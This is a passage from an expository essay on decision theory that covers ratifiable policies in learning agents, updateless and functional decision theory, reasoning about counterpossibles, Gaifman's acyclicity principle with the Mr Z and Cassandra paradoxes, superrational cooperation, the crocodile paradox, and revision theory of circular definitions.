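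The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy settles at some σ that isn't ratifiable. Then some act is worth more, given σ, than an act the agent keeps choosing. The estimates eventually reflect the difference, so the agent moves away from σ, which contradicts the assumption that its policy settled there.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box, and the transparent box contains 5. An agent that always takes only the opaque box gets 10 each time. But if it occasionally tries taking both, it gets about 15 on those tries, because the opaque box is still almost always full. The agent learns that taking both boxes is better and does so more often. The opaque box is then full less often, and the agent ends up with 5.

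Bell and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical example. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. The careful days may go better because there are fewer accidents. But if the car is always careful and other drivers know it, they cut in front of it, and the measured advantage no longer holds.

An agent that stops experimenting can avoid the theorem's conclusion. If it always takes one box and has hardly ever tried taking both, its estimate for taking both may stay too low, so it keeps following the better policy. Bell and colleagues prove that such an agent must still meet a weaker condition: all the acts it keeps choosing are equally good given its policy. Every pure policy meets this condition. An agent can therefore one-box because it has failed to discover what it would gain by switching,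 but this is not a reliable way to reach the better policy.

In some problems the agent cannot converge at all. One example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper published in the 1970s. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who can predict his policy, will wait in the city where he is more likely to be. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man does, and survival is worth 10. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 is the only ratifiable policy, and it is also policy-optimal, with a value of 5. But a common type of learner always gives one act a probability close to 1 and uses the rest to experiment, so it cannot converge on this policy or any other.

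Smoother learners can also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/3. They prove that a broad class of learners almost surely never converges to this policy or any other. When a learner gets close to the ratifiable policy, the rewards push it away again. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but it doesn't provide a way to reach one.

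*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these results as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of learning values for acts. The agent it describes keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment, including some in which the environment depends on the agent's policy, and prefers policies whose expected value is high even under the least favourable hypothesis.

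A learner can also end up on the diagonal because of how the environment responds to its experiments. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that repeatedly faces the half-payment offer and announces an estimate of its reward each time. In the long run, it must not overestimate on average. It also considers hypotheses that recommend an act and promise a reward. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it tests the hypothesis repeatedly and finds that the promises fail. "Choose a₀ and expect 1/2" always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 1/2. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, it must also earn at least 1/2 on average, which it can do only by choosing a₀ almost all the time. "Choose a₁ and expect 1" fails every test, because a₁ pays 0 whenever the agent chooses it to test the hypothesis.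 In the learning problems of Bell and colleagues, by contrast, others respond to the agent's probabilities, so a rare experiment hardly affects what they do.

### Updateless decision theory and the diagonal

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory chooses from the diagonal by construction. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai imagines an agent that has access to its own source code S and receives an input X containing all its memories and observations. The agent has to decide what S should return, and running S would not help because the question is what S ought to do.

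Dai's answer is to treat the world as a program that calls S at various points. For each possible output Y, the agent works out how the world program would run if S returned Y on input X. Where it can't be certain, it uses its "mathematical intuition" to assign probabilities. The agent then returns the output with the highest expected value.

In counterfactual mugging, one of Dai's examples, the agent starts with $100 and someone flips a coin. On heads, the agent can give away its $100 and get nothing in return. On tails, it receives $10,000 if a predictor concludes that it would have given away the money on heads. The world program refers to S in both cases. On heads it calls S to determine whether the agent pays, and on tails it calls the predictor, which examines S.

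The value function V takes two arguments, the policy the agent follows and the policy the predictor responds to. Suppose an agent with $100 is asked to hand it over if a fair coin lands heads, and receives $10,000 on tails if a perfect predictor expects it to pay on heads. Paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050 when the predictor also responds to paying. If we keep the predictor's response fixed and change only what the agent does on heads, refusing is worth $5,100, so paying isn't ratifiable. Dai's agent uses the same policy for both arguments, so it compares $5,050 for paying with $100 for refusing, and pays.

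After finding the example of the two copies, Dai changed the theory in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* (2010) so that the agent compares whole policies. It chooses the π with the highest V(π, π), calculated with its initial probabilities.

### A formula that contains its own name

Functional decision theory generalises Dai's theory, according to Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Its central idea is that an agent should ask which output of its decision function would have the best results, bearing in mind that the same function may be at work elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, define its choice by a formula. With U for the value of the outcome, and quotation marks in place of their underlining, it reads:

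FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(U | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

P contains the agent's probabilities, x is what it has observed, and A is the set of available acts. G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, and one of its nodes stands for the output of the agent's decision function. The operation "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets that node to a given act and recalculates everything downstream of it while leaving the rest alone. E is the resulting expected value, and "argmax" picks out the act for which it is highest. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares policies instead of acts, but use this one for simplicity.)

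The theory's name appears on both sides of the equation. Without the quotation marks, the equation would be circular, because we would need to know the value of FDT(P, G, x) to calculate it. But the quoted expression on the right is only the name of a node in the agent's model. The agent can set that node to each act in turn without knowing which one it will choose. Similarly, someone can write "winner of tomorrow's race" on a chart and work out how each possible winner would affect a bet.

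The node's name includes a description of P, and P contains a probability distribution over that node, so P has to contain a description of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Kleene's second recursion theorem shows how to build such self-describing objects. The rest of the calculation is well-founded, because for each act the agent sets the node, follows the arrows and works out an average, without needing to run the whole procedure inside itself.

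In Newcomb's problem, setting the decision function's node changes both the agent's act and the prediction, so the agent compares $990,000 for one box with $11,000 for both. Causal decision theory uses nearly the same formula but intervenes on the agent's physical act, which is downstream of the decision function and has no arrow to the prediction. In terms of V, the causal theorist compares values within a column, where taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more, while the functional theorist compares values along the diagonal.

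An agent following the functional theory knows it will take one box, so it can be 99 per cent sure that the opaque box is full. An obvious objection is that it should then take both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that when the agent considers taking both, it imagines its decision function returning a different output, and in that scenario the box is probably empty. This explains why the agent doesn't change its mind, but it will hardly persuade a causal theorist that the agent imagined the right scenario.

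*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) argues the point with a case in which the agent can see what the predictor did. There are two open boxes. Taking Left sets off a bomb that will burn the agent to death, while taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that she put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. If she had expected the agent to take Left, she would have put no bomb there.

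On the diagonal, always taking Left beats always taking Right unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars, because agents who always take Left save $100 and almost never meet a bomb. MacAskill thinks an agent looking at the bomb should plainly pay the $100. Abram Demski replied beneath the critique that any decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by all the cases this account produces. Almost none of these cases contains a bomb. The reply makes the diagonal rule consistent, but it doesn't give someone already facing the bomb much reason to accept that rule.

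### The policies that the agent does not choose

Both theories need a value V(π, π) for every policy, including those the agent's procedure will not select. Whoever sets a puzzle can supply these values. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) does this systematically by including a dependence function in the specification of each decision problem. The function takes any policy the agent might have and returns the policies of everything that depends on it, so every V(π, π) can be calculated.

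An agent facing an actual predictor has to work out for itself how a policy's value depends on which policy it chooses. Suppose its procedure is deterministic and will select one-boxing. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to consider what the predictor would have done if the procedure had selected two-boxing, even though it won't. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this requires a theory of counterfactuals, and that no satisfactory one exists.

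Conditional probability does not solve the problem. If the agent is certain that it won't perform an act, the probability of performing it is zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Soares and Fallenstein consider adding a little uncertainty, so that an agent almost sure to take a poor act would take the best one only if a cosmic ray hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best act, it would then conclude that it had been damaged, and would pay to have itself reset. The probabilities are now defined, but they answer the wrong question. (The five-and-ten problem, in which an agent relies on misleading proofs about acts it does not perform, raises a similar difficulty.)

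Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their theory requires reasoning from impossible suppositions. If a function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336, so it is impossible for it to return anything else on that input. Philosophers use the term "counterpossibles" for statements about what would follow if something impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a good account of counterpossibles as the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

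Leaving the agent's own procedure out of the comparison does not avoid the problem, although Russell's vicious-circle principle might suggest doing so. The agent would work out how well it would do with each of a set of other procedures, then imitate the best. Yudkowsky and Soares show that this fails here because the predictor is predicting the procedure that the agent actually has. To value another procedure correctly, the agent must still imagine the predictor responding as if the agent's actual procedure behaved differently.

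*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) argues that nobody has a good model of such suppositions. When mathematicians assume something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. An agent that reasons this way, and falsely supposes that its theory recommends two-boxing, must accept that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. Its probabilities would also be incoherent, because it would be certain of basic arithmetic and of something that basic arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed. If it supposes that its theory gives a different answer here, it may have to suppose that the theory gives different answers to other problems too, and it might then choose an act because of its advantages in a situation it isn't in.

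MacAskill considers the gap serious enough to call functional decision theory a "promissory note". He argues that without an account of the dependence, we cannot tell what the theory recommends even in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The predictor isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so the theory seems to recommend taking both boxes. In a related argument about a concrete version of the problem, *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) concludes that if one-boxers' greater wealth counts against causal decision theory, it counts equally against functional decision theory.

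MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which things run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two machines perform the same calculation if the foreign sign means "positive" and different calculations if it means "negative", but the physical process is the same either way. If the same holds for predictors, whether V should vary with the prediction depends on how we choose to describe the predictor.

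Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may well be true, which would make its falsehood impossible. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a particular predictor would have responded to a different output. But mathematicians can consider both possibilities because they don't know which is right, whereas an agent that can work out its own choice may know that all the alternatives are impossible.

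Demski offered a different defence, arguing that updateless decision theory is perfectly clear when we can describe a problem as a game tree with a single player. The predictor's simulation of the agent is then another point in the tree at which the player has the same information and must make the same move. We can calculate V(π, π) for each policy by following it through the tree, without supposing anything impossible. He added that rival theories face similar trouble when an agent is a program that can prove facts about its own actions. The defence seems right once we have the tree. But someone has to draw it and decide that the simulation belongs with the agent's own move, and MacAskill's calculator example gives a reason to doubt that decision.

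### Replacing the impossible supposition

Schwarz asks why the agent needs to suppose something impossible. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A. Such agents could exist, so this is an ordinary possibility, and a predictor who studied one would have expected A. Barnett develops a similar approach, policy-based causal decision theory, which keeps the ordinary causal notion of dependence but lets predictions and simulations depend on the agent's policy. This raises the questions of what kind of thing a policy is and when it comes into existence, which Barnett also discusses.

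The two suppositions can give different answers. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If we suppose that the theory recommends remaining childless, the father probably had no children and the son doesn't exist, so the theory recommends that the son have children. If we suppose only that the son is the kind of person who remains childless, the father's choice doesn't change, and the son can avoid the misery. This looks like an advantage for Schwarz's version. But that version may not link two strangers who arrived at the same decision procedure independently, and functional decision theory was meant to cover such cases.

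Another approach, from *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017), uses a logical inductor, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent chooses a policy using probabilities from an early stage, when it can still assign values to all the policies because it does not yet know which one it will select. The chosen policy then uses the better probabilities from a later stage to pick an act. The early stage must come before the agent knows its own choice, but late enough for its other beliefs to be sensible. Demski called the method a "dirty trick" and had no principled way to find the right stage.

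*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes a more thorough attempt to avoid impossible suppositions. Its agents are uncertain about both their own policies and the world, and they treat the two as connected. An agent that thinks another agent works much as it does can take its own action as evidence about what the other will do, so it can calculate what would probably happen if it cooperated using only conditional probabilities. This achieves much of what functional decision theory aims for, with a firmer mathematical basis. But it works only for actions to which the agent assigns nonzero probability, so the agent must not become certain of its choice before it has finished choosing.

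## May the reasons for a choice refer to the choosing itself?

Someone who orders soup can give the soup, the price and the cold weather as reasons, but "because I am choosing soup" would be a strange reason to add. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, argues that an agent has to leave such reasons out of its deliberation, because a reason that depends on the choosing itself has the same defect as the sentence "This sentence is false". He models this rule on Russell's vicious-circle principle. The rule might seem to count against any theory that compares values along the diagonal, since such a theory values each policy on the assumption that the agent has chosen it.

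### The Irrational Man

Let s be the sentence "s is not true". If s is true, then it is not true. If s is false, then it is not true, which is what it says, so it is true. Calling s neither true nor false does not help, because s is then still not true, which again makes it true. Gaifman concludes that s has no content that could be true or false. To find out whether "the sentence on the blackboard is not true" holds, we have to read the blackboard. If that same sentence is written there, we have to read it again, and we never reach anything else to check.

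He then describes a decision with the same structure. Two boxes contain $10 each, and Adam can take either the left box or both. Before Adam chooses, Mr Z tells him that he will get another $100 if he acts irrationally. Adam is certain that Mr Z is honest and reasons perfectly. In this example, Adam acts rationally if he chooses an option while believing that no other option would get him more money.

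| | Adam acts rationally | Adam acts irrationally |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | $10 | $110 |
| Take both boxes | $20 | $120 |

Without the bonus, Adam would take both boxes. Taking only the left box therefore looks like the irrational act that would earn the bonus, and he considers doing it for $110. But if he expects $110 from the left box and $20 from both, taking the left box is rational, so he gets only $10. Taking both boxes now looks like the irrational act, but it too becomes rational as soon as he expects it to win the bonus. Whatever he chooses, he will immediately wish he had chosen the other option.

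Suppose Adam decides that the bonus is out of reach and takes both boxes for $20. Then taking only the left box would have been irrational, so it seems that choice would have earned him $110. Tossing a coin does not help either. If tossing is rational, it wins no bonus and is worth $15 on average, which is less than $20. According to Gaifman, Adam can escape only by ignoring the offer, because while he is deliberating it does not describe anything he could try to achieve. He should therefore take both boxes and accept the $20.

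The parallel with the liar sentence is inexact, because Mr Z can apply his condition once Adam has acted. If Adam had taken the left box on a whim, believing that both boxes would pay more, he would have received $110, probably to his surprise. The condition therefore means something to everyone except Adam while he is deliberating. Gaifman compares it to the remark "There is a finch in the garden, but Moore does not believe it", which anyone but the philosopher G. E. Moore can make.

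The offer also does not fit the function V(π, σ), because Mr Z's payment depends on Adam's reasons and V depends only on policies. Two people can both take the left box, and one can receive $10 and the other $110. We cannot assign a value to the policy "take the left box", even on the diagonal, until we know why the agent follows it.

### The Rational Man

"This sentence is true," which logicians call the truth-teller, leads to no contradiction whether we assume it is true or false. Gaifman considers it just as empty as the liar, because checking it always leads back to the same sentence.

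In the corresponding decision, Mr Z offers Adam the $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. But Gaifman holds that the bonus gives him no additional reason to take both. If the second box is hard to open, Adam should not spend more than $10 to open it. If he pays someone $11 to do it, he has spent $11 to get $10, which is not rational, so he also loses the bonus.

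This verdict seems to assume what it is meant to show. Suppose Adam believes that hiring help is rational and that leaving the second box shut is not. He then expects 20 − 11 + 100 = $109 from hiring help and $10 from leaving the box shut, instead of the $110 he would expect from leaving it shut if he thought both were rational. Hiring help is then rational by Gaifman's definition, which depends only on what Adam believes, so Mr Z owes him the bonus and his belief was correct. If Adam instead believes that hiring help is irrational, that belief is also correct, just as the truth-teller can consistently be called either true or false. No contradiction forces Adam to ignore the bonus, so the case for ignoring it needs other support.

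### Cassandra's two predictions

The bonus conditions refer to rationality explicitly, but in a third example the loop is harder to see. Clive asks his friend Eve for a loan of $1,000 and promises to pay it back with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree until she meets Cassandra, who is known for predicting how people will behave. Cassandra warns her that Clive will probably not keep his promise, but also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

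Eve combines her own probabilities with Cassandra's, giving Cassandra a weight that depends on her record. Refusing the loan is worth 0. With the figures that Gaifman supplies, lending has the following values:

| Outcome of lending | Utility | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability | Combined, Cassandra's weight 0.8 | Combined, Cassandra's weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
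| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Clive does not repay | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Expected value | | 8.9 | −3.3 | −0.86 | 0.36 |

Cassandra's record gives her a weight of 0.8, so Eve should refuse to lend the money. But if Eve refuses, Cassandra's prediction that Eve would lend it turns out to be false. This lowers Cassandra's weight to 0.7, and lending is then worth 0.36, so Eve should have lent the money. If Eve does lend it, the prediction comes true, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and lending is worth less than −0.86, so Eve should have refused.

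If Cassandra's weight is w, lending is worth 8.9 − 12.2w, which is positive only when w is below about 0.73. The paradox therefore arises only if one failed prediction lowers her weight below that point. If the weight fell only to 0.75, lending would be worth −0.25, and Eve could refuse without regret.

The paradox does not depend on expected values, either. Suppose Eve follows any adviser who has been right at least 80 per cent of the time in five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her heart and lends the money. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve takes her advice, Cassandra's record becomes seven out of nine, or 78 per cent, and Eve should have followed her heart. If Eve lends the money, the record becomes eight out of nine, and she should have taken the advice.

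This resembles the half-payment offer, in which neither pure policy was ratifiable, except that the payment there depended on the program's choice. Eve's decision doesn't affect Clive's honesty or Cassandra's ability to judge it. It only changes what Eve will know about Cassandra. Gaifman argues that Eve cannot rely on Cassandra's expertise in making a choice and also treat that choice as evidence of the expertise. She should ignore the prediction about herself, take the advice about Clive and refuse the loan. The failed prediction then becomes part of Cassandra's record for the next time someone consults her.

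Jonah is Cassandra's counterpart, a prophet whom people believe. Suppose Jonah has a weight of 0.7, gives the same warning about Clive and adds that Eve will take his advice. If she refuses to lend, his weight rises, perhaps to 0.8, and refusing was right. If she lends, his weight falls, and lending was right. As with the truth-teller, either answer supports itself, and Gaifman thinks Eve should ignore Jonah's prediction about her too.

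### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman writes a choice in the form "I make A true, for reasons R", where A describes something the agent can bring about. Under his acyclicity principle, R may refer to any available option, but may not refer in an essential way to the act of choosing among them. R may still refer to other people's choices and to the agent's own past and future choices.

A reference to the choice is essential if the agent cannot restate its reasons without it. Suppose an investor is slowly working out which of two investments has the higher expected value, and a friend who calculates faster says, "I know you'll choose the first one." The investor can reasonably stop calculating and choose the first, even though the friend's remark was about the choice. The friend has in effect reported the result of the calculation, so the investor can restate the reason as "the first one has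 the higher expected value", and the reference to the choice is not essential.

This test may be harder to apply than it looks. Leitgeb (2002), in *What Is a Self-Referential Sentence?*, shows that simple definitions of self-reference depend on wording. "Either it is raining or it is not, or this sentence is not true" refers to itself, but it is logically equivalent to "Either it is raining or it is not", which does not. If a sentence counts as self-referential when *some* equivalent sentence refers to itself, then practically every sentence is self-referential. If *every* equivalent sentence must refer to itself, perhaps none is. Leitgeb was writing about sentences, not reasons, but Gaifman's test has the second form, so almost any reason might pass it if restated cleverly enough.

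The principle also has a probabilistic version, which avoids some of this trouble. Gaifman calls an event a given-world event if the agent thinks its choice has no bearing on the event. He requires choices and given-world events to be probabilistically independent, so if X is a choice and Y is a given-world event, then P(Y | X) = P(Y).

Suppose a woman has to decide whether to accept a risky job. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she carries a gene that makes people bold, but only a 0.2 chance given that she declines the job. These two probabilities commit her to a forecast of her own decision, because her probability of declining cannot be more than 0.625. If it were, her overall chance of having the gene would be below 0.5 even if she were certain to have it given that she accepts. So any link between a choice and a given-world event carries information about how likely the choice is.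 For Eve, independence means that lending the money must not count as evidence about Cassandra's skill.

A reason may refer to the choosing when the choice is a signal. Someone may go to the airport to meet a friend who needs no help, because the friend will know that he chose to come. This reason refers to the choosing only as something another person will have a belief about. Adam could even use this exemption to win the bonus for irrationality from a less perceptive Mr Z. If Mr Z did not know that Adam had heard about the bonus, Adam could take only the left box to look irrational.

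Gaifman thinks it is pointless to send such signals to oneself. Someone who does should count as two people with a shared payoff, like the heroine of Godard's film *Breathless*, who reports her lover to the police to convince herself that she does not love him.

People also sometimes choose how to choose. A shopper might think it degrading to be guided by price, and so decide to buy whatever is least advertised. Gaifman handles this with levels of norms, like Russell's levels of propositions. A second-level norm selects a first-level norm, which selects the act. Each level applies only to lower levels, so no norm has to evaluate its own selection.

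### The argument from deliberation

Gaifman insists that the principle follows from what it is to choose for reasons, and that the paradoxes of Mr Z and Cassandra merely help us notice it. If its only purpose were to dispose of those paradoxes, it would be rather ad hoc. If Mr Z offers Adam $100 for raising his arm, Adam can raise it for the money. If Mr Z offers $100 for *choosing* to raise it, the best Adam can do is raise it in a way that convinces Mr Z that he meant to. Even if Mr Z had a device that could detect real intentions, it would make no sense to ask Adam to produce the right intention for the device because, as Gaifman puts it, "I cannot try to have an intention in order to have this intention."

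He makes the same point about morality. A person can try to do the right thing, but cannot also try to do it for the right reasons, because the reasons are already right or wrong when the person starts trying. Rationality works the same way. An agent can choose an act that serves its preferences, but it cannot bring about its own reasons for choosing it.

This seems convincing as an argument against choosing an act for the sake of choosing it. But Gaifman extends the ban, "by the same logic", to every reason in which the choosing plays an essential part, which is a much larger claim. Someone who takes her own choice as a sign of what her twin will do is drawing an inference, not trying to produce an intention or a reason.

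He argues for the extension on the grounds that an agent's reasons help determine its choice. If one of those reasons is an estimate of how likely the agent is to choose A, the estimate affects that likelihood. He says this implies Isaac Levi's thesis that an agent cannot know its choice while it is still deliberating, and Wolfgang Spohn's thesis that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own options. But "if I choose A, my twin will too" is not an estimate of how likely the agent is to choose A, unless the agent also has a separate opinion about the twin.

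### Superrational cooperation

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended that kind of inference in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (*Scientific American*, 1983). He discussed how ideally rational people, whom he called superrational, should act when they know that the others are equally rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two superrational players face the same problem, so they will reach the same answer. Either both will cooperate and get 2 each, or both will defect and get 1 each, so each player should cooperate.

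*Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Hofstadter as denying that this involves "any mystical kind of causality". He meant only that if reasoning leads one rational person to cooperate, it will lead the others to cooperate too. He also remarked that a letter he had written posing such a dilemma "did not allow choice; it demanded reasoning".

Gaifman replies that the argument is cyclic. The players' moves match only because both players choose rationally, so the reason for cooperating refers essentially to the choosing. He adds that the argument undermines itself. If it is sound, the other player will accept it and cooperate, and defecting against a cooperator yields 3 instead of 2. He also doubts that there is always a single rational act. Two people who add the same column of figures will get the same total, and we can know this before we know the total, but only because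 we know that there is just one correct total. Hofstadter needs to show that the Prisoner's Dilemma also has just one rational choice.

Gaifman still rejects the argument when identical twins replace the rational strangers, if it relies on the twins reasoning alike. But he accepts a version that does not mention reasoning: given certain facts, the other player is likely to make the same move as me, so cooperating has the higher expected value. With the payoffs used here, cooperating has the higher expected value if the probability of a match given cooperation and the probability of a match given defection average more than 0.75.

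The facts have to show that one player's move depends on the other's, and similarity alone is not enough to show this, though David Lewis had suggested that it was. With payoffs of 1,000 for mutual cooperation, 1,001 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, the average has to exceed only 0.5005, and Lewis thought that even moderately similar players would reach this. Gaifman compares similar players to two identical coins tossed in separate rooms. The coins will land heads about equally often, but we can't use the result of one toss to predict the other.

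Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the dispute to a condition that many game theorists impose, that supposing a different move of one's own must not change one's opinion of the other player's move. If a player believes that the other will match her move, then cooperating is the best choice given her beliefs and preferences. Bonanno models this with two possible states, one where both players cooperate and one where both defect. The player believes she is in the first state, and when she supposes that she defects, she considers the second. Her beliefs violate the game theorists' condition but are logically coherent. If that is right, a player who cooperates for this reason may be wrong about the world, but her reasoning isn't circular.

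### Does the charge apply to policy selection?

An agent that compares V(π, π) across policies will cooperate with its twin, because cooperating is worth more than defecting on the diagonal. Whether its reasoning is cyclic in Gaifman's sense depends on why the moves match. Suppose two machines run the same deterministic program on the same input. An engineer can explain why their outputs match without mentioning rationality or deliberation, so the shared program is the kind of fact that Gaifman allows. The agent can calculate every value on the diagonal before choosing, and it cooperates because cooperating has the higher value. But if the agent expects the moves to match only because both players are rational, the values on the diagonal depend on a claim about how rational players choose, and the reasoning is cyclic.

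Functional decision theory covers both kinds of case. When another machine runs a copy of the agent's code, the copy provides the required fact. The theory needs something close to Hofstadter's premise to link the agent to a stranger who arrived at the same way of thinking independently.

The other half of the charge, that the argument for cooperating undermines itself, seems weaker. This objection compares V(C, C) = 2 with V(D, C) = 3, where C is cooperating and D is defecting, so it changes the agent's own act and holds the twin's fixed. The agent infers that the twin cooperates from the conclusion it has just reached about its own choice. But the acyclicity principle forbids an agent to use its own forthcoming choice as a reason. An agent that obeys the principle therefore cannot use this argument to defect, even if it also cannot use Hofstadter's argument to cooperate.

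Some policy selection falls under the exemption for signalling. For example, the trading program's policy of refusing to pay works only because of what the researcher believes about it.

### Newcomb's problem without the predictor

Gaifman takes one box in Newcomb's problem, even though he rejects superrational cooperation. He thinks the predictor confuses matters by introducing a needless cycle, in which a prediction of the agent's choice becomes a reason for making it. So he removes the predictor and gives Eve a long series of trials instead. In nearly all of them, the opaque box is full when she takes only that box and empty when she takes both. She sees the same pattern when other people play, and then she can watch the box being filled or left empty beforehand.

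The acyclicity principle requires her to be consistent, but it does not settle what she should do, because she must first decide which events her choice bears on. If her choice has no bearing on the contents of the box, the contents are a given-world event and must be independent of her choice, so taking both boxes is better. If her choice does bear on the contents, she may let their probability vary with it, and taking one box is better.

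Causation usually settles this, and it favours taking both boxes. If Eve's friends could see into the opaque box, they would want her to take both, whatever they saw. Gaifman acknowledges the force of this argument, but asks whether Eve can honestly maintain, after all those trials, that her choice has no bearing on what she finds. He likens this to seeing a coin land tails 90 times out of 100 and still betting on heads at even odds because the coin is symmetrical. He understands an agent as someone who can affect the outcome by choosing, and Eve can get rich by taking one box. He therefore concludes that the contents of the box are not a given-world event, even though they are already fixed.

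Lewis said that nature discriminates against people who take both boxes, and that this was not his fault. Gaifman answers that nature can also discriminate against intelligent people. They can do nothing about it, whereas anyone can take one box. He imagines a world in which people play tens of thousands of rounds for $10,000 in the opaque box and $10 in the other. He predicts that he would soon switch to taking one box, and suspects that Lewis would too.

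The same reasoning might wrongly lead the woman with the job offer to decline it in order not to have the gene for boldness. The repeated trials distinguish the cases. Eve can vary her choice as she likes, and the box is full or empty according to what she does each time, but her genes would stay the same however often she changed her mind. This defence works only where the agent has tested the connection for itself. It gives much less support to taking one box in the original problem, where the agent chooses once and knows only the predictor's record with other people.

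### The crocodile

In *Mind the Croc!* (2016), Stamatios Gerogiorgakis argues that an agent can obey both Gaifman's and Spohn's principles and still end up in a cyclic choice. His counterexample is the Crocodile Paradox, in which a crocodile that has seized a child promises the parents that it will return the child if they correctly predict what it will do, and eat the child if they don't.

| Parents' prediction | The crocodile returns the child | The crocodile eats the child |
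|---|---|---|
| "You will return the child" | The prediction is right, so the crocodile keeps its promise | The prediction is wrong, so the crocodile keeps its promise |
| "You will eat the child" | The prediction is wrong, so it should have eaten the child | The prediction is right, so it should have returned the child |

The liar sentence is paradoxical as soon as someone utters it. In the crocodile paradox, the loop starts only if the parents predict that the crocodile will eat the child, as Gerogiorgakis points out in a passage quoted in *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox* (Spalding, 2025). He treats the problem as a game with four possible outcomes, one for each combination of a prediction and an act. One of them is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side would do better by changing only its own choice. In that outcome, the parents make this prediction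 and the crocodile eats the child.

The parents have an ordinary reason to predict that the crocodile won't return the child. If they predict that it will, a hungry crocodile can eat the child without breaking its word. They don't need to estimate how likely they are to make either prediction, or to refer to their own choosing, so they seem to comply with both principles. Yet if the crocodile eats the child, the prediction was right and it should have returned the child, and if it returns the child, the prediction was wrong. Gerogiorgakis calls the result a "rationality gap", because each of two combinations makes the other look better and nothing determines which choice is rational.

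A defender of Gaifman could argue that the promise causes the problem. Once the parents have predicted that the crocodile will eat the child, it cannot keep its word whatever it does. A crocodile that always keeps this promise is therefore as impossible as the village barber in Russell's paradox, at least if the parents are free to say what they like. The parents should instead ask what a real crocodile would do when it could not keep its word, and that question is not cyclic.

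This seems a good answer to the claim that the parents have no rational choice. But it places the fault in the description of the game, which the acyclicity principle does not address. The principle lets reasons refer freely to acts, and the parents' prediction is an act. Under the crocodile's promise, the outcome of that act depends on whether the prediction is true, which in turn depends on the outcome.

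## Can a circular definition of rational choice still give answers?

Gaifman thinks an agent should ignore any reason that leads back to the choosing itself. By contrast, Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap argue in *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993) that a circular definition, in which the term being defined occurs in what defines it, can still be meaningful. We can't read directly from the definition which things the term applies to, but we can guess and then use the definition to correct the guess.

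According to Bruni (2019), in *Addressing circular definitions via systems of proofs*, people already use something like a circular definition when they measure. To check that a table is a metre long, we hold a metre rule against it. We are then using the definition "x is a metre long if something is a metre long and x is the same length as it". This gives an answer because we assume that the rule is a metre long, so the answer is only as reliable as that assumption.

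### Revising a guess

A small example comes from Gupta, in *Finite Circular Definitions*. Let a and b be two different objects. An object is G if and only if it meets one of these conditions:

- It is a, and at least one of a and b is G.
- It is b, and neither a nor b is G.

We can't apply this definition directly, because to find out whether a is G we already need to know whether a or b is G. Suppose we start by guessing that nothing is G. Then b meets its condition and a doesn't, so we revise our guess to say that only b is G. Under that guess, a meets its condition and b doesn't, so we revise it again to say that only a is G, and further revision doesn't change this.

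| First guess at what is G | After one revision | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | b | a | a |
| b | a | a | a |
| a | a | a | a |
| a and b | a | a | a |

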